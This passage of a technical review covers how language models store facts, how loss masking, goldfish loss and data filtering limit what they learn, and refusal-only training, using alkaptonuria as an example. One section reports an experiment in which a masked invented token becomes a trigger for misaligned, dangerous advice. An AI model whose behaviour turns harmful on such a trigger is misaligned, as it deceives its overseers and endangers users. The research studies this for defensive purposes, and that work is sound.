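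Morris and colleagues say little about the gap between the two figures. They describe the lower one as an estimate made through quantisation, which means storing parameters in fewer bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss and tested quantisation separately. The difference in training data is a likelier explanation. Every token in a random string counts towards the total. A model trained on biographies also has to learn sentence patterns, the names of 300 universities and how to get from a person to the right detail in any wording, none of which is included in the formula above. Consistent with this, capacity fell slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies written by a language model, which added irrelevant details.

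Longer training probably isn't the main reason the two results differ, since Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that going beyond 1,000 exposures would add capacity. The number of exposures does matter for random strings, though. Morris and colleagues tracked one model as it trained on datasets of different sizes. In the largest, each of 8 million strings appeared only about 250 times, and the model stored little more than half as much as it did from smaller sets. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The lower figure is more useful for facts about named subjects.

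### Other text that slows learning

In a further experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li made useful biographies one eighth of the training tokens and filled the rest with "junk data": biographies of 100 million other people, so many that each appeared only rarely. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, the model had stored only about a twentieth as much about those people as a model trained for 100 exposures without junk. More exposures closed most of the gap. Compared with the same junk-free model at 100 exposures, the model trained with junk stored a third as much after 300 exposures, two thirds as much after 600 and about three quarters as much after 1,000.

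The harm depended on the filler's content. When the filler repeated the details of just 1,000 people over and over, the model learned the useful biographies as well as it did without filler. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography also reduced the shortfall at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and eliminated it at 300. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of a web page could have a similar effect.

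The knapsack theory explains the recovery. Each junk fact is far rarer than each useful one, so a well-trained model should not store junk in place of useful facts. The theory doesn't explain the twentyfold shortfall at 100 exposures, because it doesn't account for training time, and the junk in this experiment mostly slowed learning.

### Other text that is worth more

Web text competes with facts more strongly than junk does, because it is full of patterns that lower the loss on later text. Gu and colleagues mixed web text with invented biographies, each containing five details, and used it to train models from Pythia, an openly available family of research models, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each time a biography appeared, they shuffled its sentences and chose one of five wordings for each detail. They tested the model by giving it the start of a sentence like those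 in its training data, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and requiring an exact completion. This is an easy form of production because the model doesn't have to answer a question. Guessing scores 0.44%.

They first varied model size, up to 410 million parameters, with 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens. At each mixing ratio, accuracy stayed near zero below a certain model size, then climbed quickly to above 60% as size increased. That threshold was lower at higher mixing ratios.

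They then kept the model size fixed and varied the ratio. The accuracy of a model with 70 million parameters stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.25. Averaged over three runs, it was 0.8% at 0.25, 7.3% at 0.3, 27.5% at 0.35, 40.4% at 0.4 and 58.1% at 0.45. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, was still no more accurate than guessing at 0.3 but reached about 80% at 0.4.

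The smaller model's climb is steep, but more gradual than the jump from nothing to everything that the theory describes. Exact scoring can also make learning look more sudden than it is, because a model that has narrowed a birthplace down to three cities gets little credit. Gu and colleagues therefore checked the loss, which would fall as the model narrowed the options, and found a similar transition. This is some evidence that the model doesn't hold much partial knowledge below the threshold.

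The models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same pattern across mixing ratios, but Gu and colleagues only had the resources to train them on 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively, less than one token per parameter. Those runs are weak evidence of where the threshold would lie after full training.

### Share of training against number of exposures

In runs of the same length, a lower mixing ratio also means fewer exposures to each biography, so these results alone can't show which of the two matters. Gu and colleagues separated them by training the 70-million-parameter model for longer at lower ratios, so that each biography appeared about 400 times in every run.

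| Share of biographies in training | Total training tokens | Accuracy, all details | Birth date | Degree subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 billion | 87.1% | 79.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | 39.7% | 17.0% | 50.8% |
| 0.2 | 64 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The same number of exposures led to almost complete learning in one run and none in another. At a ratio of 0.2, accuracy on the degree subject was barely above the 1% expected from guessing. Gu and colleagues extended training at that ratio to 512 billion tokens, about 3,000 exposures per biography, and accuracy stayed near zero. The 410-million-parameter model also failed at 0.2 after four times the usual training, about 200 exposures.

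The 320,000 biographies hold about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what 70 million parameters could store at 2 bits each, so lack of capacity can't by itself explain the smaller model's failure. According to the theory, the model lowered its loss more by using that capacity for web text.

It is less clear whether a model below the threshold would never learn the biographies or would just take too long. Gu and colleagues measured how much training the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a given accuracy. Above a ratio of 0.4, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training needed. Below 0.4, the training needed grew much faster, and at 0.25 it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher ratios predicted. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, but a finite run can't confirm the theory's implication that training below the threshold never succeeds.

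The two sets of biography experiments are consistent if we account for the rest of the training text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments, 1,000 exposures to each fact were enough to fill the model's capacity because it had nothing else to learn. When they added junk data, it took up training steps but contained little worth storing, so more exposures to the facts made up for most of the drop in what the model learned. In Gu and colleagues' mixtures, the small model could still reduce its prediction error more by using its capacity for web text than for biographies, even after 3,000 exposures. The number of exposures needed to learn a fact therefore depends on the size of the model and the other material in its training.

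*Neurograf v1* (2026) provides newer but less direct evidence. It describes five Romanian-first language models of different sizes, trained on a fixed dataset. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, received about 791 tokens per parameter, and the largest, with 6 billion, received 22. The largest scored 65.0% on a factual test, and the smallest scored far lower despite receiving more training data per parameter. This is consistent with size limiting how many facts a model can learn, although larger models may also be better at understanding the questions.

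*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* found more gradual learning. Its 360-million-parameter models trained on ordinary text with invented facts inserted, and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. But multiple choice gives more credit for partial knowledge than exact completion does, and average accuracy can rise smoothly even if each fact has its own threshold. In a training run of fixed length, inserting a fact more often also raises its share of the training text, so the result doesn't show whether the number of exposures or the share produced the improvement.

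### Learning more from less

If a fact's share of the training data decides whether a model learns it, discarding some facts should help the model learn the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model, which had learned nothing from 1.28 million biographies at a ratio of 0.2. They held the ratio fixed and discarded biographies at random, so that each remaining one appeared more often. Accuracy rose to 23.5% when they kept a quarter of the biographies, 37.5% when they kept half and 39.8% when they kept 56.25%, but it was only 1.2% when they kept 62.5%.

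These percentages appear to refer to the whole original set. When a quarter of the biographies remained, the scores for university, employer, degree subject and birth city were all just under 25%, as they would be if the model had learned nearly all the biographies it was trained on and none of the others. If the percentages do refer to the whole set, the model learned about 94% of the remaining biographies when a quarter were left, 75% when half were left and 71% when 56.25% were left.

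These runs can be compared with the earlier ones on the full set by each biography's share of training, which is the mixing ratio divided by the number of biographies. The exposure counts below are approximate.

| Biographies in training | Mixing ratio | One biography's share, in parts per ten million | Exposures | Accuracy over all 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million, four times the training | 0.2 | 1.6 | 200 | Near zero |
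| 1.28 million | 0.3 | 2.3 | 75 | 0.5% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 90 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 1.28 million | 0.4 | 3.1 | 100 | About 80% |

The model failed in every run where each biography's share of the training data was 2.5 parts per ten million or less, and succeeded in every run where it was 2.8 or more. The number of exposures did not separate the failures from the successes, since the model failed in a run with 200 exposures and succeeded in one with 90. The two runs at 3.1 parts had similar results, with about three quarters of the people learned in one and four fifths in the other, although the overall mixing ratio was twice as high in the second.

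Discarding biographies made general performance slightly worse. Compared with a model trained on web text alone, the loss on web text was about 0.02 higher and the average score on five general tests was about one percentage point lower. Under the theory, this would happen because the biographies now take up capacity. But the run that kept 62.5% of the biographies showed a similar decline and learned almost nothing from them, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

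The other remedy is to restate each fact in fewer words, so that it appears more often within the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues tested this on the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, each with ten paraphrases. They continued training a 410-million-parameter model with these texts as a tenth of the training data, and added entries that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When the entries amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned twenty times as many. Discarding half of the biographies, without adding entries, also quadrupled the number of facts learned.

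A threefold rise in frequency could produce a twentyfold gain if many facts were just below the threshold for being learned, so the result fits that explanation. The entries may also have helped by putting the birth date right after the name, since in a longer paragraph the model has to pick the date out from more text.

### Tracing the threshold across sizes

To measure how the threshold changes with model size, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups and made some groups far more common than others. Together, the biographies made up 1% of the training tokens. For each model, they went through the groups from most to least common and recorded the frequency at which accuracy first dropped below 80%. This frequency fell as model size increased, with the measured exponent of 1.152 compared to the predicted 1.283.

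Models learned the most common groups even though biographies made up only 1% of the text. The ratios of 0.25 and 0.3 in the earlier experiments are therefore not general limits. They were that high because the biography text was divided equally among hundreds of thousands of people.

Gu and colleagues also looked for the pattern in released models, using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Nobody had counted how often each fact appeared in the models' training data, so they used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a stand-in. They defined a model's threshold as the lowest popularity above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, though the rate differed between families.

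This check supports the relation between model size and rarity more than a sudden cut-off. Even if accuracy rose smoothly with popularity, the point where it reached 60% could still shift as models grew. The fit across model families is also loose. When Gu and colleagues used it in reverse to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

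Rare skills, at least simple ones, can apparently fall below the threshold just as rare facts about people can. In another experiment, researchers replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a collection of mathematical web pages with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, then mixed the collection with general web text. Accuracy again changed sharply with model size and mixing ratio. A typical run covered less than 5% of the 99 million possible problems, yet the model solved 60% of new ones, so it had learned a procedure. In a similar task, which asked for the largest of 30 numbers, the 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples when the mathematical collection made up half of the training data.

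### A hundred repetitions of one sentence

So far, this section has treated every exposure to a fact as equal, whatever its wording. An earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), shows that wording can determine whether a model can use what it has stored. The model was first trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned (given a shorter round of further training) on questions and answers about half of them. It then had to answer the same kinds of question about the other half.

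When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It answered 96.6% correctly when each person had five biographies, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled. Larger models and longer training didn't fix the poor results with single biographies, even at 682 million parameters and 1,350 exposures.

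Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause by training a simple classifier to read each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on a single fixed text about each person, the classifier could hardly identify Anya's employer until the words immediately before it. The model had learned that a person with this birthday, birthplace and university works for Meta, and a question that gives only her name leaves those details out. When the model had trained on varied biographies, the classifier could identify all six details almost as soon as the name had appeared.

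The model had encoded the facts in both cases, in the sense that Calderon and colleagues use the word. In later experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on one fixed wording stored only slightly less than 2 bits per parameter, but could use almost none of that knowledge to answer questions. Models trained on varied wording could use most of what they stored. A measured capacity such as 2 bits per parameter can therefore include a lot of knowledge that a user would never get by asking.

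Rare subjects tend to have few descriptions as well as few mentions, which could be a second disadvantage. Training on well-covered subjects can partly offset it. In the 2023 experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to 100,000 people who had one biography each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Adding the celebrities raised accuracy on questions about the other people from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% with more realistic biographies, although the text about those people hadn't changed. The model had learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach details to a person's name, and it did the same for the other people.

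A model might likewise learn from many accounts of common diseases to link a disease's name to its treatment, and then do so for alkaptonuria from a single textbook paragraph. But the helpful examples had to resemble the poorly covered ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities with general text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved, but it still struggled to answer questions about the people with one biography. Models in these experiments also went over the same biographies hundreds of times, so those people lacked varied wordings but not necessarily exposures. The result is about retrieving stored facts, and doesn't show that celebrities help a model store a fact it has seen only twice.

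Questions in the training text can help in the same way. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each biography appeared in only one wording.

### What invented biographies leave out

The detailed measurements come from models with at most about a billion parameters, and many from far smaller ones. Since the threshold falls as models grow, the frequencies at which a 70-million or 410-million-parameter model fails can't be carried over to a current system. The exponent could in principle be used to estimate the frequencies for larger models, but it is based on a narrow range of sizes and one kind of fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) includes larger models, but it studies how models learn to compare things,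 which is a different task from recalling a fact. It found in controlled runs that the composition of the training data determines which phases a model goes through, and found the same phases in openly documented models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model three times at each ratio, but the cost of training kept them from doing so for all their experiments. The comparison of shares in the table makes it unlikely that the collapse between 56.25% and 62.5% is due to chance, but its exact position might shift in another run.

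A more serious limitation is that the facts were uniform, and the sharpness of the threshold may depend on that. Every biography in the main experiments was equally common, equally hard to learn and unrelated to the rest of the text, so whatever led the model to store or ignore one applied to all of them. The details of a real rare subject differ in frequency and difficulty, and these experiments can't show how many of them a model would learn.

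## Training experiments: text a model reads but is not trained to predict

In the biography experiments, every token counted towards the loss. If developers mask the loss on "nitisinone" in passages about alkaptonuria, those passages don't train the model to predict the drug's name, but the model can still learn something about the drug by predicting the words that follow.

### One masked word

For example, a developer could mask only "nitisinone" in the sentence "Adults with alkaptonuria take nitisinone, which lowers the homogentisic acid in their blood". For simplicity, each word here counts as one token and the comma doesn't count.

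| What the model has read | Next word | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with alkaptonuria | take | Yes |
| Adults with alkaptonuria take | nitisinone | No |
| Adults with alkaptonuria take nitisinone | which | Yes |
| Adults with alkaptonuria take nitisinone which | lowers | Yes |
| Adults with alkaptonuria take nitisinone which lowers the | homogentisic | Yes |

After "take", the model still assigns a probability to every possible next word, but masking excludes this prediction from training. The drug's name, "nitisinone", then enters the input, and the model can use it to predict later words through attention, which lets it draw on what it computed at earlier positions. If the model gives "homogentisic" too low a probability, the gradient flows back through attention and changes how the model processes "nitisinone".

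If the developer masks a longer stretch, the model's predictions at most positions inside it are not scored, because the next word is masked too. As Wang and colleagues point out, training then adjusts the model's internal state at those positions only to help it predict later unmasked words.

Masking a word everywhere also makes the model less likely to produce it, even though the loss contains no penalty for producing it. Probabilities must add up to one, so each scored prediction raises the probability of the correct word and slightly lowers that of the others, including the masked word, which is never the correct answer.

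Wang and colleagues call their method Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate, or SLUNG. It treats masking as one of several possible losses for words that a model should read but not write. With $m_i = 1$ for such a word and $m_i = 0$ for any other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \Big[(1-m_i)\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + m_i\, f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big].$$

In the masked form, $f_\theta = 0$. In the unlikelihood form, $f_\theta = \log\big(1 - p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big)$, which penalises the model for assigning probability to the word. If the model gives "nitisinone" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 2.3, but at a probability of 1/1000 it is about 0.001. The unlikelihood form therefore has a strong effect on words the model already gives a high probability and almost none on words it was unlikely to produce.

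### How much unscored words matter

Yuan and colleagues measured how much a model learns from words by using them as context. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a large collection of web text with wrong ones that seemed plausible after the preceding words, then trained a version of GPT-2 on 9 billion tokens of the altered text. In one run, they masked the loss on only the wrong tokens. If the wrong tokens harmed the model mainly because it learned to predict them, masking should have removed most of the harm.

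Masking the loss on the wrong tokens removed none of the damage. The masked model was slightly worse at predicting clean text than one trained on the wrong tokens in the ordinary way, and with a second kind of model, SmolLM2, the two methods came out about equal. Yuan and colleagues recovered about 40% of the damage in both kinds of model when they instead kept the loss and marked the wrong tokens in the input, so that later predictions could take the mark into account.

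Masking also removed a tenth of the prediction targets, which may explain part of its failure. But in separate runs, Yuan and colleagues found that wrong tokens did more damage when they were only in the context, with the right tokens kept as targets, than when they were only in the targets. Text that a model isn't trained to predict can therefore still change it substantially. However, the damage was a rise in loss on ordinary text, so the experiment can't show whether the model stored any of the words in the context.

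### What makes a masked detail worth storing

In Gu and colleagues' theory, the value of a bit of storage is how much it lowers the loss. This suggests that a masked detail is worth storing only as far as it helps the model predict scored text, though Gu and colleagues did not consider masked text or test this inference.

Suppose a developer masks the loss on "nitisinone" in "Adults with alkaptonuria take nitisinone" but trains the model to predict the next sentence, which describes how the drug works. If there are 16 equally likely mechanisms, storing the right one for nitisinone reduces the model's loss by four bits each time such a passage appears. With enough passages, the link from the drug to its mechanism is worth storing. Storing the link from the disease to the drug doesn't reduce the loss on the mechanism, because the drug's name is already in the input when the model predicts the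 mechanism.

A model trained only on passages where it reads the name "nitisinone" but is not trained to predict it should be able to explain what nitisinone does but not name the drug for alkaptonuria. It might still pick nitisinone from a list of four drugs. If it has learned that nitisinone lowers homogentisic acid, and that people with alkaptonuria have too much of it, it can connect the two once it sees the name.

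Now suppose the scored sentence after the masked name is "A specialist should supervise the treatment of any rare inherited disorder." This sentence would be equally likely after any other drug for a rare disease, so recognizing that the passage is about a rare inherited disorder helps the model predict it, but storing something specific about nitisinone does not. The rule therefore predicts that the model will learn to identify the topic and store nothing about the treatment.

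Both cases assume that a model gains little by storing what it can read in its input. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, and gave some emails an invented four-digit code. They trained the models to predict the rewritten email, including the code, but not the original. When the code was visible in the original, the models could copy it, and even after many repetitions they showed almost no sign of remembering it once the researchers removed it from the input. When the original lacked the code or contained only a heavily scrambled version, models could remember it after a few repetitions.

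In that experiment, the model had to write the code in both conditions, but it barely stored the code when copying was enough. Training puts even less pressure on a model to store a masked drug name, because the model never has to write it.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) ran two experiments that roughly correspond to the two cases, using a small GPT-2 (125 million parameters) and a collection of company emails. In the first, they added an invented signature, containing a postal address and phone number, to the end of 100 emails, so the signature had little or no later text to help predict. When given the signature's opening lines, the model completed it in all 100 attempts without masking and never with masking.

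They then inserted the phrase "milk represent particular" in the middle of 100 emails and ended each with a sentence saying that someone had modified it. They masked the phrase in one version of training but scored the closing sentence in both. Given the phrase, the model trained with masking produced the closing sentence 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the model trained without it. Kosireddy and Lucas say this difference may be an artefact of small samples. In 100 attempts at free writing, the model trained with masking never produced the phrase, while the other produced it in 6%.

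The model had therefore learned to respond to particular masked words when the text it was trained to predict depended on them. It may have needed only part of the phrase, a question Kosireddy and Lucas leave to later work. They also counted only exact reproductions, so a model that had narrowed down the telephone number in the signature would have scored zero.

Schwarzschild and colleagues use a more sensitive measure, called exposure, which ranks the true code by probability among all 10,000 possible codes. If its rank is $r$, then

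$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r.$$

Exposure is about 13.3 if the true code ranks first and 1 if it ranks 5,000th, so it can show that a model has partly stored a code it never produces. Measuring exposure for the masked telephone number would show whether the model had learned nothing about the number or had learned something, but too little to write it out.

### Recognising abuse without producing it

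Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on abusive language. They took OLMo 1B, an openly documented language model, near the end of its pretraining and trained it on the remaining 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents. They chose documents that failed the filter OLMo's developers had used to remove toxic text from the model's training data.

An automatic classifier sorted the sentences in these Reddit documents, about 212 million tokens in total, into definitely toxic (34 million tokens), possibly toxic (81 million) and harmless (97 million). The masked form left both toxic groups out of the loss. The unlikelihood form penalised only the definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the possibly toxic ones too made the model slightly worse. Wang and colleagues compared these models with the original OLMo, with a model given only the harmless Reddit sentences, and with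 one trained normally on everything.

To measure production, they had each model continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and used an automatic service to rate the toxicity of the continuations. To measure recognition, they trained linear probes on 8,000 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic and tested them on 2,000 others. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, here its last layer.

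The model trained normally on everything produced much more toxic text than the others, yet both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than it did. The harmless Reddit sentences alone didn't improve recognition, so the gain must have come from reading toxic ones. The advantage remained after Wang and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions.

Surprisingly, models recognised abuse better when they weren't trained to write it. This may be because a model's internal states in a masked sentence only have to help predict the text after it, not the abuse itself. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

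The probe shows that a model's internal state separates abusive comments from others, which takes at most one bit per comment. It doesn't test whether the model has learned what a particular comment claimed or whom it attacked. The production test is just as coarse, because it rates the tone of a continuation. The marginal-value rule would predict better recognition of abuse as a category, since replies to abuse differ from other replies whatever the exact insult was. But a model that had also stored many details of the masked comments could get the same scores on both tests.

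Masking did not keep what the model produced completely fixed either. In shorter runs with 20 million to 320 million tokens of toxic Reddit text, the masked model's output became more toxic with more of this text, though much less than under normal training. The classifier may have missed some abusive sentences, and the model would have learned to write them, or the masked sentences may have influenced its tone as context. Each of these runs used a single random seed.

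### Hidden names and visible facts

The second SLUNG experiment deals with facts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained only on the answers, such as "Roshni Rahman is best known for her work in the genre of Chick Lit", and applied the masked or unlikelihood loss to the names. They then asked the model the questions, checked whether its replies contained the first or last name of any invented author, and had GPT-4o judge whether the facts were right.

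| Model | Replies containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Trained on all words | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The models with masked or penalised names learned most of what ordinary training taught about these people and hardly ever named them. But the facts counted towards the loss in every version of the training. In the example above, the model reads the masked name and then has to predict "Chick Lit", so it learns to link the name to the genre, just as a model can learn what nitisinone does from the words after its masked name. The experiment therefore doesn't show a model learning masked facts. To test that, Wang and colleagues would have had to mask "Chick Lit" and then ask the model for the genre.

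The original OLMo had never read about these authors, yet it produced a name in 57.5% of its replies because it copied names from the questions. The figure fell to 4.1% because the trained model uses "he" or "she", or leaves out the subject, where the original often copies the name. Masking would encourage this, since the answer openings scored in training are those that begin with a word other than the name. The experiment did not test whether the model could supply an author's name from a description of the author's work, or choose the right name from four, so it leaves open whether the model had learned to get from the facts to the name.

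### Scattered gaps in a familiar text

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, used masking to stop models from reproducing their training text word for word. Their "goldfish loss" leaves out about one token in every $k$, wherever it falls:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

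where $L$ is the length of the text, $G_i$ is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of scored tokens. To reproduce a long passage, the model must guess every masked token correctly, and the chance of that falls quickly with length. Hans and colleagues give an example in which a model reproduces each memorised token with a probability of 0.999. It then completes 256 tokens without error about 77% of the time. If every third token is masked and the model guesses those with a probability of 0.95, the figure drops to about 1%.

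If training masked different tokens each time a passage was repeated, the model would eventually learn them all. To mask the same tokens each time, Hans and colleagues decide whether to mask a token by applying a hash function to the 13 tokens before it. A hash function always turns the same sequence into the same apparently random number.

A model with 7 billion parameters read 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times each during training. With ordinary training, it reproduced 84 of the articles verbatim. It reproduced none when one token in four was masked, meaning that the model read the token but was not trained to predict it. In a more realistic test, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia texts that each appeared 50 times. With one token in three or four masked, the overlap between its continuations and the original texts was mostly in the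 same range as for a model that had never read those texts.

The positions of these models' errors provide the closest test in any of the experiments of whether a model stores a masked detail. When Hans and colleagues masked every fourth token, the first difference between the model's continuation and the original fell on a masked token 92.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the hash-based mask. After 50 readings, the model usually hadn't learned the masked word. But many such words are ordinary and have close substitutes, so some errors may have changed the wording without changing the meaning.

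The model kept much of the content. On a measure of similarity in meaning, continuations scored 97% after ordinary training, 75% with one token in four masked and 5% for a model that had never read the texts. Hans and colleagues conclude that a model trained with masking can still leak paraphrases. As a rough illustration of why, suppose an article gives the same one-word detail in three differently worded sentences, and the hash masks the detail in each independently with a probability of 1/4. The chance that it masks all three is only 1/64, so the model is almost certain to be trained on the detail at least once.

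Even when a model could not reproduce a training text, it was often possible to detect that the model had trained on it. Hans and colleagues tried to do this using the model's loss on the text, with a test set to wrongly flag only one unseen text in a thousand. The test identified 97.6% of the training texts after ordinary training and about 8% when one token in four was masked. A better test, which also accounted for how easily the text could be compressed, still identified 88.5% with masking. Three quarters of the tokens were still scored, so this effect may come entirely from them rather than from the masked ones.

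Text that the models read but were not trained to predict added little to their general ability. Hans and colleagues compared a model trained to predict all 20 billion tokens it read with one that read 26.7 billion tokens but was trained to predict only 20 billion of them. The two ended with nearly the same loss on unseen text, which suggests that only the number of tokens they were trained to predict mattered.

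*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) extended the test to models with up to 8 billion parameters and masked only one token in 50. After 128 exposures, the largest model reproduced most test passages almost entirely under ordinary training, with overlap scores above 0.95, while models trained with the goldfish loss scored below 0.4. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an openly released family of models, identifies a weakness in the method. Small differences between two copies of a text change the hash, so training masks different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn from one copy the tokens masked in the other. A model is less likely to learn a rare fact this way if it appears in only one text than if it is repeated across many near-copies.

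### A marker the model never has to write

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added an invented token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model that had finished pretraining. They then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these documents, the new token stands for a "quarantine" mode, and AI systems misbehave in that mode but behave well outside it. The researchers masked the token, so that the model read it but was not trained to predict it, and compared the result with an otherwise identical model trained without the mask. They later fine-tuned the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in its instructions.

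Without the token in its instructions, the masked model was much less likely than its unmasked counterpart to give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. With the token restored, the masked model gave such answers much more often. It had learned to respond to a token it was never trained to produce. It had also learned some of the token's meaning from the surrounding text that it was trained to predict. O'Brien and colleagues asked models trained this way for synonyms of the token, and putting the most common ones in the instructions often led to misaligned answers too.

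O'Brien and colleagues say that why masking helped is still poorly understood. One possibility is that the unmasked model, which had to predict the token, learned to infer from other signs that it was in quarantine mode, and so behaved that way even without the token. The masked model would not have been trained to do this. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and the token indicates only whether a mode is on, whereas a drug's name has to be distinguished from thousands of others. The result is therefore better evidence that masked tokens can control behaviour than that a model stores details from masked text.

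### A topic that only ever meets a refusal

Suppose that, from the first day of training, a model reads about alkaptonuria only in questions that all receive the same reply, "I can't help with that." Suppose too that the developer masks the questions, so that they don't count towards the loss. Without masking, the model would be trained to predict questions such as "Is nitisinone safe for people with alkaptonuria?" and would learn the drug's name that way.

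The marginal-value rule suggests that this model would learn to recognize the topic but would not learn most of its content. It needs only enough information to tell questions it must refuse from those it must answer. The refusal is the same whether the question mentions nitisinone or vitamin C, so learning which of them works would not improve the model's performance in training. This prediction falls between two plausible intuitions. One is that the model would learn nothing about the disease, because training never rewarded it for discussing it. The other is that the model must represent the topic well in order to refuse reliably, so a little further training would bring the content out.

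How much detail a model must learn to refuse a topic depends on which questions the developer wants it to refuse. If it has to refuse every question about inherited disorders, a few general signs are enough. If it has to refuse questions about nitisinone for alkaptonuria but answer questions about nitisinone for another disease, it must learn to tell the two uses apart. A model that has often read "nitisinone" just before a refusal may also learn that the word belongs to a refused topic, without learning what the drug does or whether it works.

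The rule also applies only to what the model learns from the refused questions. The model may still be able to work out a treatment from related chemistry, as it might for a topic absent from training, and later training could teach it to give that answer. The model would then have been refusing a question it could answer, even though it had never stored the answer as a fact about alkaptonuria.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model this way from the start. Wang and colleagues began with a nearly finished model. They leave training from scratch to future work and say it would require control over the whole pretraining dataset to prevent leaks. O'Brien and colleagues started with a model that had completed ordinary pretraining.

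Researchers could test the prediction with invented diseases, each with its own invented treatment. They would train a model to predict full passages about one group of diseases. For a second group, the model would read questions that name each disease's treatment, but they would train it to predict only the refusal that always follows. They would leave a third group out of training. They would then ask the model to choose each disease's treatment from four options. For the refused diseases, the wrong options should be treatments for other refused diseases, so that the model couldn't pick the right one just because it had seen the name before a refusal. If the rule holds, the model should recognise the names of the refused diseases but choose their treatments no more accurately than those of diseases it had never read about. Clearly higher accuracy would mean that models store details they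 read even when no text they are trained to predict depends on them.

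## Training experiments: leaving a whole domain out of training

Masking one drug's name leaves the rest of medicine in the training data, so a model can still learn a lot from the surrounding text. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered the whole subject of medicine out of the training text. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text, then tested what the models could still do with medicine. They chose medicine as a stand-in for knowledge that a developer might want to keep out of a model. Medicine is the experiment's forget domain, the subject that filtering is meant to remove, and other subjects make up the retain domain.

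### Three ways to withhold medicine

Rathi and Radford compared three training treatments. For example, a classifier might label "alkaptonuria" and "nitisinone" as medical in the sentence "Adults with alkaptonuria take nitisinone, which lowers the homogentisic acid in their blood".

| Treatment | What happens to the sentence | What "nitisinone" can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | It disappears if the classifier labels the whole document as medical, and otherwise stays intact | Nothing, or as much as in ordinary training |
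| Loss masking | The model reads all of it, but training ignores the predictions of the two medical words | Only what it teaches as context |
| Token removal | The model reads a placeholder in place of each medical word | Nothing |

The forget domain covered clinically useful information, such as symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, human physiology, viruses and medical genetics. Rathi and Radford did not include non-medical biochemistry, psychiatry or public health in it. Even a perfect filter would therefore withhold only alkaptonuria itself and its drug, and the model could still learn how enzymes break down amino acids, which is close to the chemistry behind the disease.

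### What the models could no longer do

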